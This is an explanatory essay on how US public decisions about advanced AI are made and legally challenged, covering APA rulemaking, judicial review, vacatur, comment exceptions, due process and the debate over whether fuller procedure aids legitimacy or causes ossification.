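# Procedural legitimacy and litigation risk in public decisions about advanced AI

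## How public decisions about AI are made and challenged

Government decisions about artificial intelligence take many forms. A legislature passes a statute, a president signs an order, an agency writes a rule, a purchasing office stops buying from a supplier, or a county board approves or refuses a data centre. The law often requires officials to announce what they plan, hear from the people it affects, and give reasons. Procedural legitimacy is the standing a decision gets from the way officials made it, whatever its merits. Litigation risk is the chance that somebody sues and a court blocks or cancels the decision. Skipping a required step raises that risk, but it is harder to tell whether it also makes the public less likely to accept the decision.

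In the United States, the main law on federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The European Union and the United Kingdom have their own duties to consult and hear people. An agency is a government body, such as the Commerce Department or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that uses powers Congress has given it by statute. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the APA as the first government-wide attempt to systematise what agencies do. The Act sets default steps for making rules and lets people harmed by an agency's action sue the agency in federal court.

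### A reporting rule, from proposal to final text

Suppose the Commerce Department wants every company that trains a very large AI model to report the training run, the computation by which the model learns from data. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar rule in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone in the United States planning or conducting a run of more than 10^26 computational operations would have had to notify the bureau each quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

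The department first needs a statute that gives it the power to act, because careful procedure cannot make up for the lack of one. The 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defence. It also relied on an executive order of October 2023, which a later administration repealed (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute allows, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The president also needs statutory power. The Supreme Court rejected the administration's tariff programme in the same term in which it expanded presidential control over independent agencies (The Regulatory Review, *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term*, 2026).

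Once its authority is settled, the department publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice has to describe the rule, name the legal authority for it, and give readers a fair idea of what to expect. "Interested persons", meaning everyone and not only the companies the rule would bind, may then send in written data, views or arguments. In 2024 the bureau allowed 30 days for comments, from 11 September to 11 October, and asked specifically about the reporting schedule, the storage of very sensitive information, and the thresholds. In its response, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

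The department must consider the comments it receives and publish a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. These statements are rarely concise, because courts expect an answer to every significant comment. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treats a comment as significant if it raises a point that, if true, is relevant to the decision and, if adopted, would change the rule. For example, the department would have to answer a comment showing that developers could avoid reporting a large run by splitting it into two smaller ones, but not a complaint that people talk too much about AI.

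The final rule may differ from the proposal, but only as a "logical outgrowth" of it, meaning a change the public could have anticipated. The department could propose quarterly reports and settle on half-yearly ones, but if it turned a duty to report into a duty to get a licence, it would have to propose the rule again. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The agency has to follow the same steps to amend or repeal it, which is one reason to expect a rule made this way to be somewhat harder to undo.

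The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts may not impose more procedure on agencies than the law requires. So even if a safety group thought a public hearing was essential to the reporting rule, it could not get a court to order one under the APA.

### The lawsuit

A developer that sues an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) must show standing, which means a concrete injury that a court could remedy; the cost of compliance is usually enough. The dispute must be ripe (not premature) and must not be moot (already over). Congress must not have barred review or left the matter wholly to the agency's discretion. The agency's action must also be final. In March 2026, for example, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide exports of AI chips at the end of an interagency review, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for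 Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. Because a withdrawn draft binds nobody, nobody can sue over it. A successful APA suit can cancel a rule, but it never yields money damages.

The court reviews the rule by reading the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided, and does not hold a trial on whether reporting is a good idea. It judges the rule only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend it with new ones. Agencies and their opponents put so much work into comments because a study that nobody submitted during the comment period is very hard to use later.

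Different complaints meet different standards. On the meaning of the statute, the judges use their own judgment. On required procedure, they check whether the agency did what the law demanded. On the substance of the choice they apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, whose leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Under *State Farm* an agency loses if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs against the evidence before it, or reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise. (For the rare trial-like proceedings that some statutes require, courts ask for "substantial evidence" instead; the Congressional Research Service regards the practical difference as slight.)

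The Supreme Court calls this review "narrow", and a court will uphold a decision with an unclear explanation if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. Judges are sometimes especially deferential about scientific predictions, which should help a department defend a threshold like 10^26, since the threshold is partly a prediction about which models will be dangerous. But in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put a Clean Air Act rule on hold because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to one concern that commenters had raised.

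Courts review a change of policy no more strictly than a new policy. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a later administration that wants to drop the reporting rule need not prove that its policy is better, but it must acknowledge the change and give reasons for it. It must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts earlier factual findings or if people have relied on the old rule.

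### What a court can do about an unlawful rule

The usual remedy is vacatur, which ends the rule's legal effect. The court can instead order remand without vacatur, which returns the rule to the agency for repair but leaves it in force meanwhile. Judges weigh the seriousness of the defect against the disruption vacatur would cause. If the department had merely explained its threshold badly, and companies had already built their reporting systems, a court might well let the rule stand while the department wrote a better explanation. If the department had taken no comments, the court would probably vacate the rule.

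The APA requires judges to take account of "prejudicial error", which works like the harmless-error rule in ordinary lawsuits: they disregard a procedural mistake that made no difference to the outcome or to the challenger. When agencies put rules into force too early, for instance, two appeals courts denied those rules effect only for the 30 days the agencies should have waited. But courts have widely refused to call a complete failure to take comments harmless if there is, in one much-quoted phrase, "any uncertainty at all" about its effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). They reason that people who could not comment also could not build a record, so nobody can say what they might have changed.

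Vacatur is now in dispute. It differs from an injunction, which orders officials to do something or to stop. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue injunctions that protect everyone in the country, not just the parties. In a footnote quoted on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the Court said it was not deciding whether the APA authorises vacatur. Lower courts have continued to grant relief to everyone. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes one that did so, citing a 2025 First Circuit decision.

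The government argues that courts traditionally gave relief only to the parties before them, and that vacatur lets challengers seek out one friendly judge who can stop a national policy. It adds that vacatur keeps other courts from considering the rule, because the rule no longer exists. This position is not confined to one party. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts that the solicitor general argued for it in 2022, under President Biden, and that Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical". Supporters of vacatur answer that Congress was already authorising courts to "set aside, annul, or suspend" agency orders in 1906, and that the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful action gave judges the same power over it that an appeals court has over a trial court's judgment.

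If one developer successfully challenges the reporting rule and the relief covers only that developer, its competitors still have to report. Such relief would not help a safety group that sued because it thought the threshold too high, since the rule does not regulate the group. Justice Kavanaugh has argued for this reason that courts must be able to vacate whole rules. In November 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows universal vacatur, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the bid could let the government keep enforcing a rule after a court had found it unlawful.

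### When an agency may skip comment

*Rule making* (2014), a section of the U.S. Code, has two exceptions based on a rule's subject. It does not apply at all to rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, or to rules about agency management, personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. Much AI policy could fall under these exceptions, such as a condition on research grants or a standard for the models the government buys. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, suggested limiting the military and foreign affairs exception to matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, but the broad wording remains. Congress has separately exempted most export controls.

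Agencies used to take public comments voluntarily even when some of these exceptions applied, and some have stopped. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026), from Harvard Law School's environmental programme, traces and criticises this change. The health department had taken comments on rules about grants and contracts since 1971, although the APA exempts such rules, and stopped in March 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department cited the same exception when it removed a whole theory of discrimination from its civil rights regulations, arguing that the underlying statute sets conditions on federal money.

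Other exceptions depend on what a document does. An agency need not take comments on its internal procedure, on interpretive rules (its reading of existing law) or on general statements of policy, because none of these binds the public. The Commerce Department could therefore publish its view of what counts as one training run without taking comments. But courts consider a document's effect, not just its label. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit held that an EPA "guidance" document on risk assessment was a binding rule and should have gone out for comment. In 2026 a district court reached a similar result on a rule that changed how immigration appeals work, finding that much of it altered people's rights and so was not merely procedural. The court also refused to apply the exception for foreign affairs, because the government's reasoning would have covered nearly every immigration rule. The government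 has appealed.

The last exception is good cause, which lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publishes its reasons. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the APA gives the classic example of "impracticable", an accident investigation that reveals an immediate need to change air safety rules. Comment is "unnecessary" when a change is trivial or when the agency has no choice, such as after a court has struck down a regulation. It can be "contrary to the public interest" when advance notice would prompt the conduct the rule is meant to prevent. Courts read the exception narrowly and expect the agency to document the threat in the record.

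An agency probably could not justify skipping the comment period with a general claim that AI moves too fast. Courts have held that wanting to clear up uncertainty sooner is not good cause by itself. A specific, documented danger from a specific capability would be a much better argument. Agencies still claim the good cause exception often. The Government Accountability Office found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules without a proposal, and claimed good cause for about 77 per cent of those. Major rules are mostly those with a yearly economic effect of at least $100 million.

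An agency that skips the proposal has a choice of forms:

- An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the public comments afterwards. The agency is supposed to answer and then issue a final version, but often it never does. One analysis found no final version for 69 per cent of interim rules under President Obama and 82 per cent in the first Trump term.
- A direct final rule is for changes the agency thinks nobody will mind. It takes effect after a comment period unless someone objects, in which case the agency withdraws it and starts again with an ordinary proposal.
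- A final rule is normally the end product of notice and comment. Confusingly, agencies use the same name for a rule they issue with no comment period before or after.

Interim final rules are now quite safe from procedural challenge. Many lower courts used to doubt the value of comments taken after a decision, sensibly reasoning that officials who have already acted are less likely to listen. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that if an interim rule contains what a proposed rule would have contained, and the agency then takes comments and issues a final rule, any error in labelling the first document an interim rule rather than a proposal is harmless.

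An agency can avoid a ruling on whether it was entitled to skip public comment by replacing an interim rule with a final one before a court decides. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule to delay emissions deadlines for iron and steel plants, and environmental groups sued over the missing comment period. The EPA issued a final version in December, after the delay had been in force for five months. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot without deciding whether the EPA had good cause to skip comment, because even if it hadn't, the court could now provide "no meaningful relief". An agency that wants to act quickly on AI can do the same, provided it follows its interim rule with a final one.

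### Decisions aimed at one company

US law treats a rule for everyone differently from a decision about one named company. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a Denver landowner objected that state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 per cent without hearing from the owners. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that when a measure covers more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each a direct voice, and they are protected instead by their power over those who make the rules. Seven years earlier, in *Londoner v. Denver*, the Court had held that landowners whom the city had charged individually for paving a street were entitled to a hearing.

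The APA prescribes very few steps for most decisions about a single party. The Constitution fills part of the gap by forbidding the government to deprive anyone, including companies, of life, liberty or property without due process of law. To invoke this protection, a firm must first show that it has a protected interest. A licence it already holds generally counts, but the hope of a future contract generally does not. However, courts have found a liberty interest where officials shut a firm out of government work based on a damaging accusation.

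How much process is due depends on a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistaken deprivation, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him, largely because such cases depend on written medical reports, so a live hearing would add little, and because he could get a full hearing afterwards. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because people living on them could not wait for a later correction.

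Suppose the Commerce Department accuses a developer of hiding a training run and suspends a licence it needs to operate. The company has a large interest in keeping the licence. Its logs could settle the size of the run, a technical fact, so letting it respond before the suspension would catch some mistakes with little burden on the department. The department might argue that the matter is urgent or that it relies on secret intelligence it cannot share. A court would probably require at least notice of the charge and a chance to reply briefly in writing before the suspension (pre-deprivation process), unless there was a real emergency. Nobody can be certain in advance, because the *Mathews* test does not assign weights to its factors.

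The main forms of AI decision carry quite different duties:

| Type of decision | Procedure before it takes effect | Usual legal challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Votes in both houses and the president's signature, or an override of a veto; no duty to take comments or give reasons | The Constitution |
| Agency rule | Notice, comment and a reasoned final rule, unless an exception applies | APA review |
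| Executive order | No notice or comment; the president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution | Lack of authority; APA suits against agencies that carry it out |
| Export control | Mostly exempt from the APA's steps | Constitutional claims, or a claim that officials exceeded their powers |
| Procurement exclusion | Usually notice to the company and a chance to respond; some national security laws let officials act first | APA or a special review statute; due process |
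| Local permit | Set by state and local law; commonly public notice, a hearing and a written decision | State court |

The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover executive orders, because the Supreme Court does not count the president as an agency, but agencies must still follow it when they carry out an order. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a halt on federal approvals for wind energy. Agencies had defended the halt by citing the president's directive, and the court held that this was not a sufficient explanation, as Hart-Curran and Kranz recount.

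### Valid, accepted and lasting

A decision is legally valid if it meets the law's requirements. It has perceived legitimacy if people believe that officials made it properly and that they themselves ought to accept it, even if they lose by it. Its durability is how long it survives lawsuits, later governments and officials who decline to enforce it. None of these properties guarantees the others, though people often argue as if one did.

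The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a legally valid rule may not last. The Biden administration issued it as an interim final rule on 13 January 2025. It limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world and, as Jenner & Block explain, for the first time restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. No court struck the rule down, but the newly elected Trump administration abandoned it. On 13 May, two days before its requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department began to rescind it and told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

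A procedurally weak decision can also survive because nobody challenges it. In April 2025 the Energy Department repealed a regulation on the water flow of showerheads one week after the president ordered it to. The department took no comments, gave no reason except the president's directive, and did not make the good-cause finding that the APA requires. The repeal is vulnerable under the ordinary reading of the statute, but it stands because nobody sued. Nearly all showerheads already met the old standard, which may be why.

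Perceived legitimacy is the hardest of the three to observe. Some judges have suggested that public comment helps to legitimate rules written by unelected officials, and Justice Thomas has borrowed the phrase "surrogate political process" to describe it. They may be right, but an APA case gives courts no occasion to test the claim, because judges review whether the agency answered the comments, not whether the commenters became more willing to accept the rule.

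## The case for full notice, comment and hearings

The idea that public comment gives unelected officials some of the standing of a legislature is decades old. The law professor Richard Stewart wrote in 1975 that if an agency adequately considered every affected interest, its decisions "would have, in microcosm, legitimacy based on the same principle as legislation". *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, by Feinstein and Walters, also cites *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) for the idea. In that case the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's pollution limits for new coal-fired power plants.

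*Costle* is an odd case to cite for open procedure. Its passage on legitimacy argues for listening to everybody, but the court used it to help justify private meetings held after the comment period closed. Utilities had attacked the limits as too strict and environmental groups as too lax. The Environmental Defense Fund also complained that the EPA had accepted late comments and held these meetings, some of them within the executive branch and some allegedly involving pressure from Congress. The court allowed the meetings. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981) presented the ruling as a ratification of White House and congressional input.

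People who want full procedure for AI decisions tend to make four claims together. Comments give officials information they lack. Written reasons let courts and the public check the decision. A good record makes a decision harder for courts to overturn and for the next government to reverse. People who were heard accept losing more readily. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

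### Information that officials lack

An agency that regulates a technical industry usually knows less about it than the industry does. Inviting public comment is an easy way to narrow the gap, and it exposes mistakes in a draft before the rule binds anyone. The Commerce Department staff who proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations might not know that some new method achieves the same capabilities with less computation. A rival company, a graduate student or a former employee might know, and any of them can submit a comment. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators and found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

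*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments on AI from 40 federal proceedings, which included proposed rules and requests for information. It analysed the 2,664 that remained after excluding short comments, form letters and the like. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, so comments seem to bring officials new research early.

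These numbers support the general claim, but they fit less well with the version people most want to apply to AI, in which companies tell the government what only companies know. Businesses mostly cited websites. Citation counts may understate what they contribute, since a company describing its own training runs has nothing to cite. But companies choose what to put in their comments and have no duty to volunteer facts that would lead to a stricter rule.

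If comments inform agencies, final rules should depart from proposals where commenters supplied new facts, and rules made without comment should need more correction afterwards. Tran and colleagues cite one discouraging sign. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Reasons that others can check

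*Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw 2007) gives one of the fullest accounts of why officials should explain their decisions. Part of its argument is practical. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the secretary of transportation had chosen the route of an interstate highway without recording why. The Supreme Court refused to judge the choice on affidavits written for the lawsuit and told the trial court to find out the real reasons, if necessary by having the secretary testify. Officials who record their reasons when they make a decision are less likely to have to testify about it later.

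Requiring agencies to give reasons also spares judges from making policy. In the 1930s the Supreme Court struck down New Deal laws it thought unreasonable, and this discredited the practice of courts judging for themselves whether a policy is reasonable. A court that asks for an explanation leaves the choice to the agency and checks only that the agency has connected that choice to the statute and the facts. Commenters benefit too, because an agency that has to explain itself can't easily ignore a problem they raise.

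Mashaw sees a further reason for officials to explain their decisions. The link between an election and a particular threshold for AI training is very thin, so officials can't justify the threshold by saying that the voters chose it. They can appeal to their knowledge, but their explanation is the only evidence that they used it. Mashaw writes that a person who gets an order without reasons is "a mere object of the law or political power". Someone who loses but is given reasons can at least see the decision as a plausible attempt to serve a common purpose. Mashaw would therefore extend the right to reasons beyond the people who can sue.

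Giving reasons takes much more work when a court may cancel a rule over one poorly reasoned paragraph than when nobody can sue. Mashaw himself admits that this kind of review may seriously impede regulation. He also quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's answer that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist", which seems to understate the work that the threat of litigation adds.

Stiglitz (2018) argues in *Delegating for Trust* that the threat of a lawsuit makes an agency's reasons worth having. In his account, Congress delegates decisions to agencies because it lacks public trust, rather than expertise, which it could hire. In 1933, Congress itself largely settled how to separate commercial from investment banking, but in 2010 it left much of that question to agencies. Voters suspect legislators of serving wealthy special interests, and legislators have no easy way to prove otherwise.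 An agency can earn trust more easily because it has to follow set steps and give reasons, and a court can reject its decision if it doesn't.

*The Reasoning State* (Stiglitz, 2022) reports experiments in which requiring decision-makers to give reasons and face review made them more trustworthy, even when they had a financial motive to stray from their instructions. A review on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog notes that applying these findings about individuals to whole agencies is an extrapolation.

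When courts barely review a decision, as with export controls on AI chips, Stiglitz's view implies that the official explanation should earn little trust because nobody can test it. Mashaw's view implies that the explanation should still have some value to the people the decision affects. Both views imply that officials should make fewer indefensible choices when they have to explain themselves.

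When the decision concerns a single company, the same argument supports a hearing. Judge Henry Friendly listed eleven things a fair hearing might need, including an unbiased tribunal, notice of the grounds, a chance to answer, knowledge of the opposing evidence and a statement of reasons. The statement of reasons keeps the hearing from being a sham because it must rest on the evidence the parties presented.

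### A record that lasts

An agency that has taken comments knows most of its opponents' arguments before they sue and can answer them in the record the court will read.

A full record is also supposed to restrain later governments. In *State Farm*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had rescinded a car-safety rule without discussing whether to amend it instead. The Supreme Court wrote that, on that point, the agency had "submitted no reasons at all". An administration that wanted to scrap the AI reporting rule would have to explain why it no longer found the extensive evidence for the rule persuasive.

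A larger record also increases litigation risk, because an agency can be challenged for failing to answer any significant comment, as the EPA was in *Ohio v. EPA*. Love thinks agencies write with this risk in mind. They often cite comments they reject, particularly from well-resourced groups, to build a defensible record while keeping control of the policy.

Bringing the parties together beforehand doesn't seem to keep rules out of court either. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency drafts the proposal with representatives of the main interests. Supporters promised that this would reduce conflict, but Cary Coglianese, a law professor, found that people challenged the resulting rules in court about as often as ordinary ones.

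A fair test of full procedure would count every ground on which agencies lose in court, including inadequate responses to comments, and compare how often rules with and without full records survive lawsuits and changes of president. Counting only losses over missing comment periods would prove little, since agencies that hold comment periods will lose fewer of those cases. Even a very good record protects a rule only if somebody is willing to sue over its repeal, and nobody was willing to do so for the showerhead rule.

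### Losing after being heard

The remaining claim is psychological and draws on the study of procedural justice, or how people judge the fairness of a process apart from whether they like its result. In the 1970s John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, studied how people want third parties to settle their disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the power to choose what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. They argued that people will let a judge decide if they keep enough control over the process, because putting their own case is the best remaining way to protect their interests. On this account, people value a voice because it might change the result.

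E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation in the 1980s. People want to know where they stand in the groups they belong to, and they take an official's conduct as a sign. Whether or not they win, they conclude that they count if officials hear them out and answer politely, and that they don't if officials ignore them.

These explanations have different implications for comments that arrive after a decision, as with an interim final rule. A late comment is worth very little to people who want control, but it is worth something to people who want standing, as long as officials seem to take it seriously.

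Tyler's later work divides a fair process into four elements. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, group two of them, voice and neutrality, under how officials decide. People have voice if they can speak before the decision, and officials are neutral if they apply consistent rules to the facts instead of following their own biases. The other two, respect and trustworthy motives, concern how officials treat people. Officials show respect by being courteous and observing people's rights, and show trustworthy motives by seeming to care about people's needs and explaining honestly what they did with people's arguments. A comment period by itself provides only voice. If the head of the agency has already announced the final threshold on television, commenters have little reason to trust the agency's motives.

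According to this theory, people obey more willingly when they are treated fairly. Tyler and Mentovich argue that threats work badly where the government can't watch people, and that threats can weaken people's other motives for complying. That should matter for AI, since officials can't watch every training run. But the research they review mostly concerns police, courts, doctors and employers, whom people deal with directly. Very few people deal with the Bureau of Industry and Security, and a rule on AI training mainly binds companies, which don't have self-esteem that unfair treatment could hurt.

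In *Creating Trusted Regulatory Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Lind and Christiane Arndt-Bascle argue that the findings apply to regulation, but only if people can see that the process was fair. Regulators often fail to show this. An OECD survey of 34 countries and the European Commission found that most required public consultation, but regulators replied directly to commenters in only a minority.

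How treatment affects people also depends on whether they regard the authority as their own. In one experiment, Berkeley students thought less of themselves after an experimenter in a Berkeley sweater treated them rudely, but not when the experimenter wore a Stanford sweater. Americans who feel that the federal government is not theirs may not care much how it treats them.

If the theory holds for AI rules, people the decision goes against should accept it more readily if they had a real chance to comment. The effect should also appear among people who only read about the process, and it should weaken when people believe officials had already made up their minds.

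### Who takes part

Defenders of full procedure disagree about whether ordinary notice and comment is enough. Kenneth Culp Davis, an administrative law scholar, called it one of the "greatest inventions of modern government", and many still consider it the right default. Anyone may comment, and the agency must give the same answer to the same point whether a big company or a schoolteacher raises it.

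Others accept the aim but reject the method. Jim Rossi and Kevin Stack, whose work Feinstein and Walters discuss, argue that the people who take part are deeply unrepresentative of the public. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) likewise describes notice and comment as dominated by repeat players who can afford the technical work.

The disparity between organisations and individuals seems to start before the agency reads any comments. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of EPA rulemaking, found no conclusive evidence that the agency treats the two groups differently within the same rulemaking. The gap lay in which rulemakings each group joined. In the AI proceedings that Tran and colleagues studied, about three quarters of the comments were too short to include in the analysis, and individuals had written four fifths of those short comments. Answering every comment fairly doesn't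 help people who never sent one, and it probably does little for people who sent only a paragraph.

Rossi and Stack want agencies to name early the groups they expect to hear from, and then to answer for whether those groups took part. Nikhil Menezes and David Pozen suggest mini-publics, groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who discuss a question with a facilitator and recommend an answer. Some supporters of participation object that a small group standing in for the public may crowd out everyone else.

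Havasy (2023), in *Relational Fairness in the Administrative State*, asks when people have a moral duty to obey an agency, not merely when they believe they have one. He answers that everyone a decision might affect must have the chance to deliberate with the agency while it is deciding. He considers notice and comment illegitimate by this standard and proposes other ways of making rules. He also wants courts to review agencies' reasoning more leniently, so his version of fuller participation might bring less litigation risk.

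These reforms wouldn't serve all four claims equally. One good letter from a chip engineer may improve a technical rule more than a hundred randomly chosen citizens would, although the engineer represents hardly anyone. If the aim is acceptance, or a moral claim to obedience, the hundred citizens matter much more. Who writes in therefore matters less to someone who defends notice and comment for the information it brings than to someone who defends it as a miniature legislature. In Feinstein and Walters' own experiments, ordinary notice and comment had the weakest effect of the methods they tested.

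### Why AI might strengthen the case

A few companies hold most of the knowledge about the strongest AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently determine which systems companies run internally, what those systems can do or how the companies use them. Compulsory reporting would address this gap better than public comments, because a regulator can't request documents from a developer it doesn't know the law covers, and it can't count on that developer to volunteer them in a comment. Comments would help mainly by catching mistakes in the design of the reporting duty.

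The facts are also in dispute. Tran and colleagues note that AI's capabilities advance faster than the evidence about its effects, and that no single body can form an expert consensus. Without a consensus to rely on, officials who consult only the experts they already know may well hear just one side. An open comment period makes the other side harder to ignore.

The best of these arguments is that the right to comment extends to people who have few other procedural rights. Mashaw observed that American law protects the companies an agency regulates much better than the people who would benefit from regulation or who suffer indirectly from decisions about others. A developer that loses its licence can demand reasons and go to court. The people its model might harm generally can't demand a hearing, or sue if the agency does nothing, so they have no right to reasons either. But they have the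 same right as the developer to comment on a proposed rule. If that right is worth much, AI rules that went through comment should contain protections that these people asked for and the companies did not.

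## The case that procedure costs more than it returns

The right to comment on a rule is worth little if the agency never finishes the rule. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019), a law review article by a University of Michigan professor, starts from a puzzle. Republicans in Congress had proposed a bill requiring agencies to hold oral hearings, with cross-examination, before issuing their most important rules. Opponents said it would make major regulation slow or impossible. If adding steps helps people who want less regulation, removing steps should help people who want more, yet the Democrats had no bill to remove them.

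Bagley's explanation is that lawyers on the left believe procedure makes agencies legitimate and stops special interests from controlling them, which he thinks is largely a myth. He accepts that procedure has benefits and that the right amount balances speed against legal rights and public accountability, but he thinks American law requires far too much.

### Who gains from delay

Each required step takes staff time that an agency could spend on its main job. It also creates a queue, because the same few managers oversee many projects at once. Besides notice and comment, the AI reporting rule would require the Commerce Department to justify collecting the information under the Paperwork Reduction Act, consider the burden on small businesses, get approval from the White House's regulatory review office and, if it were a major rule, wait 60 days before putting it into effect. Each of these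 duties looks harmless alone, and Congress and successive presidents added them one at a time.

Delay can keep a rule from ever taking effect, because opponents use the time to lobby and the officials who wanted the rule leave. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security had not yet issued a final version of its AI reporting rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

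Bagley argues that procedure favors people who want less regulation. It slows good rules and bad ones, and under *State Farm* it slows repeals too, but a government can weaken a rule without repealing it. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Commerce Department could therefore, without asking anyone first, tell its staff in May 2025 not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule. Bagley concedes that courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration from suspending Obama-era rules without proper procedure. His claim is about the net effect over time, and he bases it on reasoning about incentives, not on a count of cases.

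He also thinks procedure favours people who can pay for it. Companies send agencies detailed estimates of what a rule will cost them. Thomas McGarity and Ruth Ruttenberg found that these estimates were usually too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The people a rule would protect seldom know enough about the industry to correct the estimates, and they also find it harder to sue. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a safety group's challenge to a car-safety standard the group thought too weak, because a statistical increase in risk was too speculative to count as an injury. A suit claiming that a lax AI threshold raised the chance of a catastrophe might well fail for the same reason.

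If the EPA audit described earlier is representative, money matters mainly because it determines who takes part and who can sue, not because officials favour organisations.

### What people want from an agency

Bagley's last premise is that procedure has an ambiguous overall effect on perceived legitimacy. People may respect an agency because it is capable, informed, prompt, responsive and fair. Procedure can make an agency better informed and fairer, but it also makes it slower. Bagley adds that bad decisions more often come from too little money, poor leadership or badly trained staff than from a missing procedural step. If an agency has only three people who can evaluate a frontier model, requiring it to answer 500 comments won't improve the evaluation.

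He is right that lawyers had mostly assumed the public cares about procedure, but he had no data of his own showing that people would prefer speed. Feinstein and Walters have since measured how patient people are, and found them more patient than his argument suggests.

A wider political movement has adopted Bagley's view. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, counts the journalist Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government technology, among the "abundance liberals" who have embraced it. Abundance writers want government to deliver more of what people need, such as housing and clean energy, and argue that rules meant to keep officials open and accountable have become a major barrier.

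Bagley worries mostly that procedure stops agencies from regulating, while abundance writers worry that it stops projects from being built. For AI these concerns can conflict, because a general cut in procedure would speed up both a limit on training and approval of the power line to the data centre where the training happens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asks for binding regulation of AI but faster approval of the drugs it may help discover. Drugs now typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline.

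### Ossification

In 1992 McGarity popularised the word "ossification" for what he thought had happened to American rulemaking. An agency that expects a lawsuit commissions more studies and writes a longer justification. When a court faults part of that justification, other agencies write even longer ones. Eventually officials issue informal guidance instead of rules, settle for weaker rules, or leave old rules unchanged.

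Much of the evidence for this comes from the histories of particular agencies. In the best-known one, published in 1990, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how the federal car-safety agency largely stopped writing ambitious new standards after courts rejected some of its earlier ones in the 1970s. It turned to recalls, which courts were more willing to uphold. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of more than seven years. The agency that writes them must hold a public hearing if an objector requests one, and it faces a stricter standard of review than most agencies, so its record is better evidence about heavy procedure than about ordinary rulemaking.

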